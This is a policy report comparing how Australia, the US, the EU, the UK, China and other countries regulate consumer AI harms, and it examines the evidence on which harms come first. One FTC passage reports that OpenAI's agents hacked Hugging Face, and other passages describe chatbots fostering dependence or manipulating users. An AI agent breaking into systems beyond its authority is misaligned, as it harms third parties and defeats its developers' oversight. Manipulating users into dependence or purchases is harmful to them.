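Each provider would have to assess in writing the risks its service poses in Australia, at least once a year and before any change that could create new risks. Adding a voice or long-term memory to a chatbot might be such a change. The assessment would have to identify the foreseeable risks, the features that cause them and the people they may affect. It would also have to record how well the provider expects its safeguards to work, and why. Providers would have to keep these documents for six years and give them to the regulator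 within 30 days of a request.

That regulator is the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's authority for online safety. Companies have an incentive to assess themselves leniently, so a lot depends on whether the commissioner can check their assessments. The draft allowed the commissioner to set the benchmarks for these assessments, demand reports on a service's safety and order companies to publish information about their risks. It also had provisions on "sock puppet" identities, or fake accounts. The industry group DIGI later objected to the regulator's power to use them. Its concern about privacy is understandable, but an official who poses as a 13-year-old can see how a companion app responds to a child of that age, which is hard to learn from the company's paperwork.

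If the commissioner believed a company was failing in its duty, she could issue a formal warning or direct it to take specific action. The maximum civil penalty was 60,000 penalty units, which Australian statutes use to set fines. A second Mondaq (2026) briefing puts the maximum for a company at A$109.2 million.

The communications department estimated the cost to Australian businesses at A$1.408 million a year. That is very little for a duty covering so many websites and apps, but the estimate excludes foreign companies, which run most of the largest platforms. The department also foresaw that cautious services might remove more material than the law required, and that very small ones might worry about rules not meant for them.

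### What Parliament changed

Wells introduced the bill on 15 October. The House of Representatives passed it by 96 votes to 38 on 28 October, and a Senate committee released its report on the bill on 20 November. The Senate passed an amended version by 36 to 23 on 25 November, and the House approved it the same day. The vote counts come from Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* (2026).

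The draft bill would have let the minister add new kinds of harmful content without a vote in Parliament. The opposition Coalition said the draft left "too much power in the hands of the Communications Minister", in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* (2026). Wells removed the clause before the bill was introduced, according to her comments to journalists in The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids*. Removing it protects free speech from a minister who wants to suppress criticism, but also makes the law slower to adapt when a new AI product causes an unlisted kind of harm.

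Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House, proposed an amendment on chatbots. The government accepted it after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had spoken of his alarm at people who call a chatbot their best friend. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), the amendment adds to the bill's list of harms any material or conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and encourages a child's dependence on it "in place of human relationships". Children may still use chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

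This amendment bears more directly on companion apps than any other change to the bill. Sewell Setzer's case, as his mother describes it, fits the wording closely, but most cases will be less clear. Both parts of the definition must apply, so a warm and affectionate character is allowed if it doesn't make a child dependent. A regulator would then have to show that the app, rather than shyness or trouble at school, had drawn the child away from other people. The amendment does not protect adults.

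The duty also seems to have changed. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the final version as requiring services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". "Appropriate" is looser than "reasonably practicable", and companies cannot look to workplace safety law for its meaning in the same way. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists sections on the clarity of the standard and on privacy and cost as matters to take into account. The commissioner's guidance will probably matter a great deal in the first years.

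The government needed the Greens' votes to pass the bill in the Senate, and the Greens obtained two important changes. The first changed the penalties. The maximum is now A$109.2 million or 5% of a company's global turnover, whichever is greater, according to *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026). The percentage is the larger amount only when turnover exceeds about A$2.2 billion, so it affects a company the size of Google but not a start-up with a popular companion app, which the fixed sum could already bankrupt.

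The second change gave Australians a right to sue for breaches of the duty, alone or as a group. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, explains in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) that the original framework aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated way to claim compensation. They would have had to rely on the regulator to act. Information Age reports that the right covers AI services as well as social media. A family in Megan Garcia's position could then argue that the company had breached a legal duty, without first having to establish, as she did, that an app counts as a product. The family would still need evidence from inside the company, and the annual risk assessments could help if a court ordered their release.

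Goel also reports that companies would have to submit those assessments to the regulator at least once a year, whereas the draft had required them only on request. But Wells said the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website.

Opponents continued to object to the amendments. Opposition Leader Angus Taylor called them "an attack on free speech", and the Coalition's communications spokesperson, Sarah Henderson, said the law relied on undefined concepts of harm. DIGI said the process was rushed and the law was vague. The US ambassador had warned that American companies would bear a disproportionate share of the burden. Of these complaints, vagueness is the most relevant to small AI developers, and it is a common weakness of duties of care.

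None of these measures is in force yet. Under the draft's timetable, the commissioner's new powers against "nudify" apps start the day after Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law. The duty of care starts twelve months later. If the final law keeps that timetable, the duty will apply to companies no earlier than late November 2027. The existing industry codes, some of which already apply to AI services, stay in force until the duty replaces them.

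### The other four streams

Privacy reform has moved furthest of the four. The government published a draft of the second round of reforms and took comments until 18 September 2026, according to Mondaq. A separate Children's Online Privacy Code is due for registration in December 2026. The law firm Gadens (2026) expected the reforms to change the rules on consent and on how companies collect, use and disclose personal information. These changes matter for chatbots because people share so much personal information with them. A user who agreed to let a companion app store her chats may not have expected the company to sell them with the business, as Character.AI now proposes to do.

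The consumer law stream began with a much weaker commitment. Leigh's task is to "examine options", which could lead to new rules or a decision that none are needed. In August, Gadens advised businesses that use personalised pricing or purchasing agents to prepare for possible new obligations. Treasury's 2025 finding doesn't settle whether the traveller, the airline or the company that made the agent bears the loss when a purchasing agent buys the wrong ticket.

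In the workplace stream, AI safety became one of five agreed priority areas for the Artificial Intelligence Workplace and Employment Forum. The forum is consultative, so its recommendations would take effect only if a minister acted on them. In August, Gadens was still telling employers to watch for what the forum might propose.

The stream on automated decisions has the longest history. In July 2023 a royal commission into Robodebt recommended reform. Robodebt was a government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, often unlawfully. Three years later the ministers promised to develop a framework for federal agencies.

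### Old policies under a new name?

Fraser criticised the priorities in the week of the joint release, calling them "mostly old policy initiatives" that the government had neglected for months or years. He could give a date for nearly every one. The duty of care and the promise to consult on privacy both went back to 2024. He also found it hard to see why consumer risks had become urgent nine months after Treasury had more or less dismissed the need for new law.

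The ministers wrote that the priorities "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts", which concedes that the efforts were already under way. They claimed to be speeding them up, and the record since July partly supports that claim. Fraser had called the duty of care a "possible bright spot" and wondered whether the government could deliver it, and Parliament passed it four months after the release. The privacy reforms reached a public draft.

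The July list's contribution is harder to judge. The government was already drafting the duty of care in May and might have introduced it in October even without the list. The provisions that most help users of AI products also came from elsewhere. An independent member of Parliament proposed the amendment on chatbots, and the Greens secured the right to sue and the larger fines.

Fraser also asked how the five streams fit together and who would coordinate them, and this criticism has held up better. For a company that sells a shopping agent to families, Wells's law governs what the agent may expose a child to, Rowland's reforms would govern what it does with the family's data, and Leigh's review may decide who pays for its mistakes. If the three sets of rules define an AI service differently, the company will have to work with three definitions and the family may not know where to complain.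 The Greens have called for a digital complaints ombudsman, and Biometric Update reports that the government may appoint one in future.

The Office of AI is the obvious candidate to coordinate this work because it sits in the Prime Minister's department. White & Case say it will coordinate the design of the AI Standards and ensure a common approach across government. The Prime Minister's release links the office only to the standards, and the joint release on consumer priorities doesn't mention it. Fraser could not tell what powers or resources the office would have, or whether it would have any part in the five streams. He wanted a clearer relationship between the office and the AI Safety Institute, more independence for the institute, and stronger powers to hold companies to account. In November the government instead proposed a new regulator for developers of frontier models.

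## Who sets the priorities in other countries?

Australia has published a list of consumer priorities for AI, but few other governments have. Elsewhere, the priorities appear in the laws legislatures pass, the rules ministries issue and the cases regulators bring.

### United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and the White House all set priorities. They disagree about which harms matter most and who should have final authority.

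#### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers (FTC, 2025). Its questions covered the whole product, including how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, check for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, and use what people tell the chatbots. Mostly only the companies know the answers.

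The commission issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so it would need to bring a separate case to penalise anyone. All three commissioners voted for them. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called protecting children online a top priority of the "Trump-Vance FTC", a phrase that suggests how closely the agency's agenda follows the President's.

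The public learned on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was running a much wider investigation of the AI industry. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who expected it to look at harm to consumers from "rogue" AI systems. That summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and other developers made similar admissions. But the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure, so the hack can't be the only reason for the investigation.

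According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC had announced no legal action against either company by early November, but Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

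The FTC's idea of consumer harm broadened considerably between the two inquiries. The first concerned a teenager who confides in a chatbot. The second concerns an agent that breaks into a company's servers, which harms that company first, and consumers only if the agent exposes their data or the developer has misled them about safety. The commission's demands cover marketing materials and privacy policies as well as safety incidents, so it may be considering a deception case. Ferguson also sees the systems as tools that followed instructions rather than acting on their own, a view that makes it easier to hold the companies responsible.

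The US institute had no visible part in the 2025 orders. The announcement names staff from the FTC's own Bureau of Consumer Protection as the leads and doesn't mention the institute. The 2026 investigation extends to METR, a private research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to analyse their incidents. The FTC therefore wants evidence from technical evaluators, though in this case not from a government one.

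#### State laws and lawsuits

In the United States, the states have passed most of the rules written specifically for chatbots. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) counts 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care since 2025, from 49 states and the District of Columbia. More than half of those states had enacted at least one by June 2026.

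California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Users can also sue under the law, and *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) points out that this means nobody has to wait for a regulator. New York's rules for minors, due in January 2027, go further by restricting features that build emotional dependency. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, which its governor signed over the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies.

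State attorneys general, most of them elected, choose priorities through the cases they bring. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* (Mackie, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while concealing risks, collecting children's data without meaningful parental oversight and causing behavioural addiction. Eight more states sued the company in October over harm to minors. That month, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the Character.AI bankruptcy setting out the issues any sale would have to address, according to the National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*.

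Tulfo and Liu write that lawsuits over children's deaths helped start this wave of legislation. Families such as Megan Garcia's therefore had a large influence on priorities, although they held no office. The lawsuits also help explain why state lawmakers have concentrated on minors and suicide, because emotional harm to a lonely 50-year-old is less likely to end in a lawsuit that legislators hear about.

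In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills copy measures that have not worked for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls would help only parents who know their child uses the app.

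Congress has been slower. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would require age checks and ban AI companions that simulate relationships with minors. The full Senate had not scheduled a vote by June.

#### The dispute over state law

The White House wants Congress to set one national standard. Its attempts to get one have turned the question of consumer priorities into a dispute over preemption, in which a federal rule overrides a state one.

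In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its legislative framework. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists harm to children, AI-enabled scams and household energy prices among its subjects. The framework is the nearest American equivalent to Australia's list of consumer priorities, but it makes no minister responsible for any of them. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the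 recommendations as nonbinding and note the framework's warnings against vague standards and open-ended liability. The warning about liability matters to consumers because liability was the basis of Garcia's case.

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Comment on White House National AI Policy Framework* (2026) welcomed the passages on scams and children's data but also asked for money. The federation's AI director, Ben Winters, said the administration had only cut and hampered the agencies that protect consumers. The criticism is limited but fair, because a priority may change very little without staff to enforce it.

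The FTC is also involved in this dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. The FTC is thus arguing against some state laws passed to protect consumers while it investigates AI companies on consumers' behalf.

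In May, before any court had ruled on the Colorado law, the state replaced it with a weaker one that relies on notices to the public. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original. Federal pressure also seems to have mattered in Utah, where a Republican lawmaker, Doug Fiefia, wanted large developers to publish child protection plans for popular chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House sent the state senate's leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died. Most of the bill dealt with transparency for frontier developers, so the letter doesn't prove that the White House objected to the part about children.

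*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December in which Matt Schruers of CCIA gave the best practical argument for a single standard. Some state laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use for this. A small chatbot company might leave the states where it can't reconcile the two. Fiefia answered that states can test different approaches while Congress does nothing, and wanted them to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

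The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would not settle their disagreement. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, far more than the maker of a typical companion app uses. The bill also leaves state protections for minors in place. The conflict between age checks and privacy would therefore remain. One of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and her party takes control of the House in January 2027.

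Trump has set up a task force on what he calls "super intelligence", with Ferguson as a vice chair (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the President's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Companion apps and shopping agents do not fit well into any of these areas.

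### European Union

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt them. The main rules for consumer AI come from four legal steps, only two of which are specifically about AI.

#### The AI Act

The AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. Companies may not sell or use AI that manipulates or deceives people in ways that seriously distort their decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. They also may not use AI to exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty with the same effect. If a companion character told a lonely pensioner it would "die" unless she bought the premium version, the ban might apply. A regulator would have to show that the plea distorted her decision and that the harm was significant. Losing her savings would probably count as significant harm, but losing a few euros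 might not.

The Act's transparency duties are easier to apply because nobody has to prove harm. From August 2026, a company must design its chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. These rules address the characters on Character.AI that claim to be real people, but they do less to protect a user who knows a character is software and is attached to it anyway.

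In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act, mainly to give companies more time. Most of the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, and providers of existing image and text generators got a short extension for adding machine-readable marks to their output. But the amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

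The Commission's November 2025 proposal, which was meant to lighten the rules, did not include this ban. While Parliament and the governments were working on the proposal, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of women and children. The images caused an international outcry, and the legislators added the ban in response.

#### Product safety and liability

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires companies to sell only safe products and fills the gaps left by more specific rules, such as those for toys. When a company assesses a product's safety, it must consider functions that learn or change over time, so the maker of a talking toy must look beyond the battery and loose parts. It is less clear whether an app with no physical object counts as a product. The regulation doesn't list AI harms. In practice, national market surveillance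 authorities set the priorities by deciding which goods to check.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It names software as a product, so a European family in Garcia's position could skip the argument that took up much of the early stage of her case. The directive would help with three other difficulties as well:

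- Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as death and physical injury. Emotional dependence would presumably need a diagnosis.
- If the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the product, which could include the developer of a language model inside an app.

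A companion app that was on the market before that date stays under the 1985 rules, at least until the company changes it substantially. The family still has to show that the product caused the harm, although courts may ease that burden when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

The Commission proposed the AI Act, the safety regulation and the liability directive before the EU AI Office existed, so the office can't have chosen these priorities originally. It now helps write codes and guidance on how companies should comply. Because it is a department of the Commission, it is also closer to new legislation than an institute in a standards agency would be.

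National regulators also use older laws that are not specific to AI. Mills reports that Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million under EU privacy law, partly over its age checks.

### United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, a week before the government launched its AI safety institute. It covers search engines and "user-to-user" services, on which people can see what other people post. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that standalone chatbots don't clearly belong to either group. A conversation with a companion character is private and involves only one person.

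The Grok affair made the gap obvious. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, investigated the social network X, where people were sharing the images. But in early February 2026 it decided not to investigate xAI over its separate Grok app, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow. An image that Ofcom could act on if someone posted it on X could be outside its reach if someone made it in the app and didn't share it.

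Soon after that, on 16 February, then Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Act's duties on illegal content, according to the German broadcaster DW. The UK government (2026) added its amendment to a crime and policing bill already before Parliament. Tech Policy Press reports that in March the government proposed related changes to a bill on children and schools.

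The House of Lords wanted a harsher approach and voted on 18 March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* says the government preferred to extend the existing regulatory system. An advantage of the government's approach is that Ofcom can look at a company's safeguards as a whole. Under a criminal offence, developers would have to worry about the worst reply a model might give, because its replies are unpredictable.

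The bills are now law, and they allow ministers to extend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Ministers write this legislation, and Parliament can normally accept or reject it but not amend it. Australia's government, by contrast, dropped a clause that would have let its minister add new kinds of harmful content. The British method can keep up with new products more easily, but it gives one minister a lot of control over what counts as a priority.

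The first announced change also leaves out the harm that had worried the minister responsible, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall. CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025) quotes her telling MPs in December 2025 that she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with AI. Duties on illegal content can deal with a chatbot that encourages suicide, since encouraging suicide is a crime, but they don't cover one that makes a 15-year-old emotionally dependent, because that is legal. The government took up children's safety more broadly in a consultation that closed in May 2026.

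The UK institute may have had some influence on Kendall. It was part of her department, and its report on trends in AI, published in the same month as her remarks, covered the use of chatbots for emotional support. But the issues that preceded the February announcement were the Grok images, two parliamentary committees' concerns about "nudification" apps, and Ofcom's lack of power, none of which required laboratory research.

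### China

China has rules specifically for AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, without needing a legislative vote. They came into force on 15 July.

The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user through text, images, sound or video. Just Security notes that ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools are exempt. This distinction works for an app sold as a virtual boyfriend but is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that a lonely user gradually turns into one, as allegedly happened with Gemini in North Carolina.

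Chinese authorities named three harms that they thought existing rules didn't fully cover: emotional dependency, psychological damage and the exploitation of vulnerable users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the resulting duties, which include safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and the elderly. Dependence is therefore a concern for users of every age in China, whereas Australia's amendment on emotional intimacy and New York's coming law cover only the young.

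In China, AI services that simulate human interaction may not produce content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour, provokes extreme emotions or promotes harmful habits, according to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Providers must also promptly identify and respond to risks to users under Article 13, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Article 19 requires an easy way to leave the service, so a company whose character begged users to stay each time they tried to log off would be unlikely to comply.

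Consumer protection is only one purpose of the rules. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) puts national security and the public interest alongside individual rights. A provider that monitors conversations for signs of distress can also monitor them for political opinions, and a user in China has little chance of challenging this in court. A democracy that copied the duty to respond to users at risk would need stricter limits on what companies do with the chats.

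China has no institute quite like the British one. A network of universities and state research bodies, the China AI Safety and Development Association, represents the country in discussions with institutes abroad. Government departments issued the rules, and the internet regulator has the central role in enforcing them.

### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and must label realistic fake images, video and sound. The Act sets stricter duties for "high-impact" uses, such as medical care and loan decisions. The science ministry enforces the Act and has promised to hold back on fines for at least the first year. The Act also gives South Korea's AI safety institute a legal basis, which few other institutes have, but the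 institute's work is research and evaluation. It opened only a month before the vote, too late to have much effect on the list of high-impact uses.

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, mainly promotes the technology and contains no fines. The Prime Minister chairs a headquarters of cabinet ministers that draws up the national AI plan. If an AI system violates people's rights, the government can investigate and advise the company. The law doesn't name consumer harms such as emotional dependence or bad medical advice, so officials have wide discretion over what to pursue. Japan's institute supports this system with its voluntary guide to evaluating AI.

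Singapore's Parliament passed an online safety law in November 2025 that provides for a new commission to help victims of harms such as intimate image abuse and damaging deepfakes. Victims can ask the commission to order the removal of material, and they can also sue. Because the law deals with what other people do online, it helps victims of deepfakes more than people who have become dependent on a chatbot. Singapore's AI safety institute does research at a university.

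### Do institutes ever choose?

A reasonable hypothesis is that legislators, ministers and regulators choose the priorities and institutes advise them. The table shows who sets the priorities in each place.

| Place | Who chooses | Instrument | Consumer harms on the list | Part of the national institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | FTC commissioners; the White House proposes laws to Congress | Orders for information, investigation, nonbinding framework | Harm to children, scams, deception, rogue agents | None visible in the FTC's 2025 orders |
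| US, states | Legislatures and attorneys general | Chatbot laws and lawsuits | Suicide, dependency in minors, misuse of children's data | None visible |
| EU | Commission proposes; Parliament and governments decide | AI Act, product safety and liability laws | Manipulation, hidden AI, intimate deepfakes, unsafe products | AI Office helps with codes and guidance |
| UK | Ministers and Parliament | Online Safety Act, extended by new Acts | Illegal content, including sexual deepfakes | Research on emotional use; effect on ministers unknown |
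| China | Internet regulator and four other government bodies | Administrative rules | Emotional dependency, psychological harm, exploitation | None visible |
| South Korea | Legislature; science ministry enforces | AI Basic Act | Hidden AI, deepfakes, high-impact decisions | Research and evaluation under the Act |
| Japan | Prime Minister and cabinet, under an act of parliament | AI law without fines, national plan | Violations of rights in general | Voluntary evaluation guide |
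| Singapore | Ministers and Parliament | Online safety law | Intimate image abuse, deepfakes | Research |

The first half of the hypothesis holds in every row, as it does in Australia. No institute picked a consumer harm and made a government treat it as a priority. The second half has much less support. Institutes may well advise governments in private, but the public record of these decisions contains lawsuits, scandals, committee hearings and elections, and almost no institute findings. Some institutes were created too late to have much influence on the original choice. The Online Safety Act became law before the British institute opened, and the Commission proposed the main EU laws before the AI Office existed.

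Within a few months, the Grok images led to a demand from California's attorney general, a new ban in the EU and a plan to extend the law in the UK. The images were public, the victims were identifiable, and anyone could see what was wrong without technical help. Emotional dependence produces no such images, and only China has made it a priority for adults. An institute's research would probably be more useful on emotional dependence than on a harm that is already prominent in the news.

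The EU AI Office and Japan's institute are partial counterexamples. The EU AI Office combines testing with regulatory powers and belongs to the body that proposes EU laws, so it is hard to separate advising on priorities from choosing them. However, its powers concern general-purpose models, and it did not originate any of the consumer rules in the table. Japan's institute made its own choice when it included privacy, fairness and toxic output in its evaluation guide. No law obliges companies to follow the guide, but those that do will test for those harms and may neglect others, such as dependence.

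Families and courts are a bigger exception to the first half. Garcia sued in 2024, before the FTC sent its orders and California passed its law. A judge then decided that an app could count as a product, a question no US legislature had clearly answered. California's right to sue, Australia's new one and the EU's liability directive will let more people bring such cases. Some of the next priorities may therefore depend on which injured users can find a lawyer.

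## What evidence shows which harms should come first?

To rank consumer harms, a government needs to know how many people each harm affects and how badly. Complaints and news reports can show that a harm has happened. Surveys can show how many people use a product in a risky way, and experiments can test whether the product causes the harm. AI companies hold records that could provide much of the missing information, but they mostly choose what to publish.

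### Complaints to regulators

Complaint data are strongest on fraud because victims usually know how much money they lost. The FBI's report for 2025 was its first to count AI-related cybercrime separately. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of US$893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 2% of all complaints in the report and 4% of the losses, based on the totals in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

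The FBI warned that the true figures could be higher. A father who gets a ransom call in his daughter's voice may never learn whether AI cloned it. The bureau could confirm AI's involvement in only US$632 million of the US$8.6 billion that victims lost to investment scams. But some complaints may involve no AI, such as those about fake trading platforms that falsely claim to use it.

Chatbots seem to produce far fewer complaints. Gizmodo obtained a year of FTC complaints about ChatGPT through a freedom of information request, and there were 93. Some users had trouble cancelling a subscription. Others reported a puppy made sick by bad feeding advice, burning skin caused by bad advice on cleaning a washing machine, or mental health problems.

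Complaints about AI fraud outnumber complaints about ChatGPT by more than 200 to one, but that ratio doesn't show how many more people fraud harms, because some harms are more likely to be reported. Someone who has lost money may report it in the hope of getting it back. Someone who talks to a companion app for six hours a day may not feel harmed, and a worried sister might not think of calling a consumer regulator. Complaints are more useful as leads. The FTC told FedScoop that they help it decide where to direct its investigations, though it still has to weed out mistakes, such as complaints about crypto services that people had confused with xAI.

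### Incident databases

Two public databases collect AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, from news reports. The crowd-sourced AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The other database belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor's software draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm). Its total is nearly twelve times that of the AI Incident Database, partly because the OECD automates its collection and includes hazards.

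In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) groups the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, but warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of how common each harm is. Scams and impersonation form the largest group, with 27 incidents, followed by political influence with 25. Synthetic sexual imagery has 12, chatbot-related risks such as self-harm have 11, and economic harms, including pricing, have five. Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, accounts for 14 of the 25 political incidents because Atherton became curious about election coverage there and worked backwards through the local news. Some of the new entries concern older events, such as an 11-year-old's exposure to sexual and violent content on Character.AI in 2024.

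Trends are also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reports that incidents in the same database rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the 2025 total had already passed 2024's. But more people were using AI, and more journalists were probably looking for its failures. The OECD says that incidents have recently attracted more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is rising while others get comparatively less. A theme may lose coverage because it involves less harm than before or because journalists no longer consider it news.

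The number of incident reports about a product depends on how often it harms someone, how many people use it, and how likely anyone is to report a case. For example, two hypothetical apps might each harm one user in a thousand, so that one with 10 million users harms 10,000 people and one with 100,000 users harms 100. If journalists report one in a thousand cases from the big app, which everyone is used to, and one in ten from the small app, which is new, each app ends up with ten reported incidents. A minister who compared the counts would wrongly conclude that the apps did equal damage, and one who divided the counts by the number of users would wrongly conclude that the small app was a hundred times as dangerous.

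Careful case collections have the same weakness. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathers 185 reports from users and people close to them. Character.AI appears in 15 of them (8%). This doesn't show that it is safer than products with more reports, because the collection doesn't record how many people used each product without harm.

### Surveys of the public

A survey can estimate a rate because it samples the whole population. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census. The researchers come mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK institute, which also used the survey in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A third of respondents had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year,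 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT were far more common for this (68%) than products designed for companionship (5%). Regulating only companion apps would therefore miss most of the emotional use.

In a second British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts found that 31% of people who regularly use language models had used them for personal and emotional support. Kirk and colleagues give a similar percentage, but of all adults, so the two figures describe different groups.

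Like Ofcom's figures on AI characters, these surveys measure exposure better than harm. People have to recognise and admit a problem before they can report it, which someone experiencing a delusion may be unable to do. The respondents to Kirk and colleagues' survey had also signed up for a trial of AI conversations, which may have attracted people who already liked chatbots.

### Company data and medical records

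AI companies can examine users' conversations directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, among users active in a given week, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so 0.15% would be more than 1.5 million people a week if the rate had stayed the same.

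OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false alarms, that the categories overlap and that later estimates may not be comparable. When events are rare, even a small error rate can distort the result. In a hypothetical example, 500 of every million users are planning suicide and the system finds 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, it adds about 1,000 people, and OpenAI would report a rate of almost 0.15% when the true rate was 0.05%. A system that missed many cases could produce an underestimate instead.

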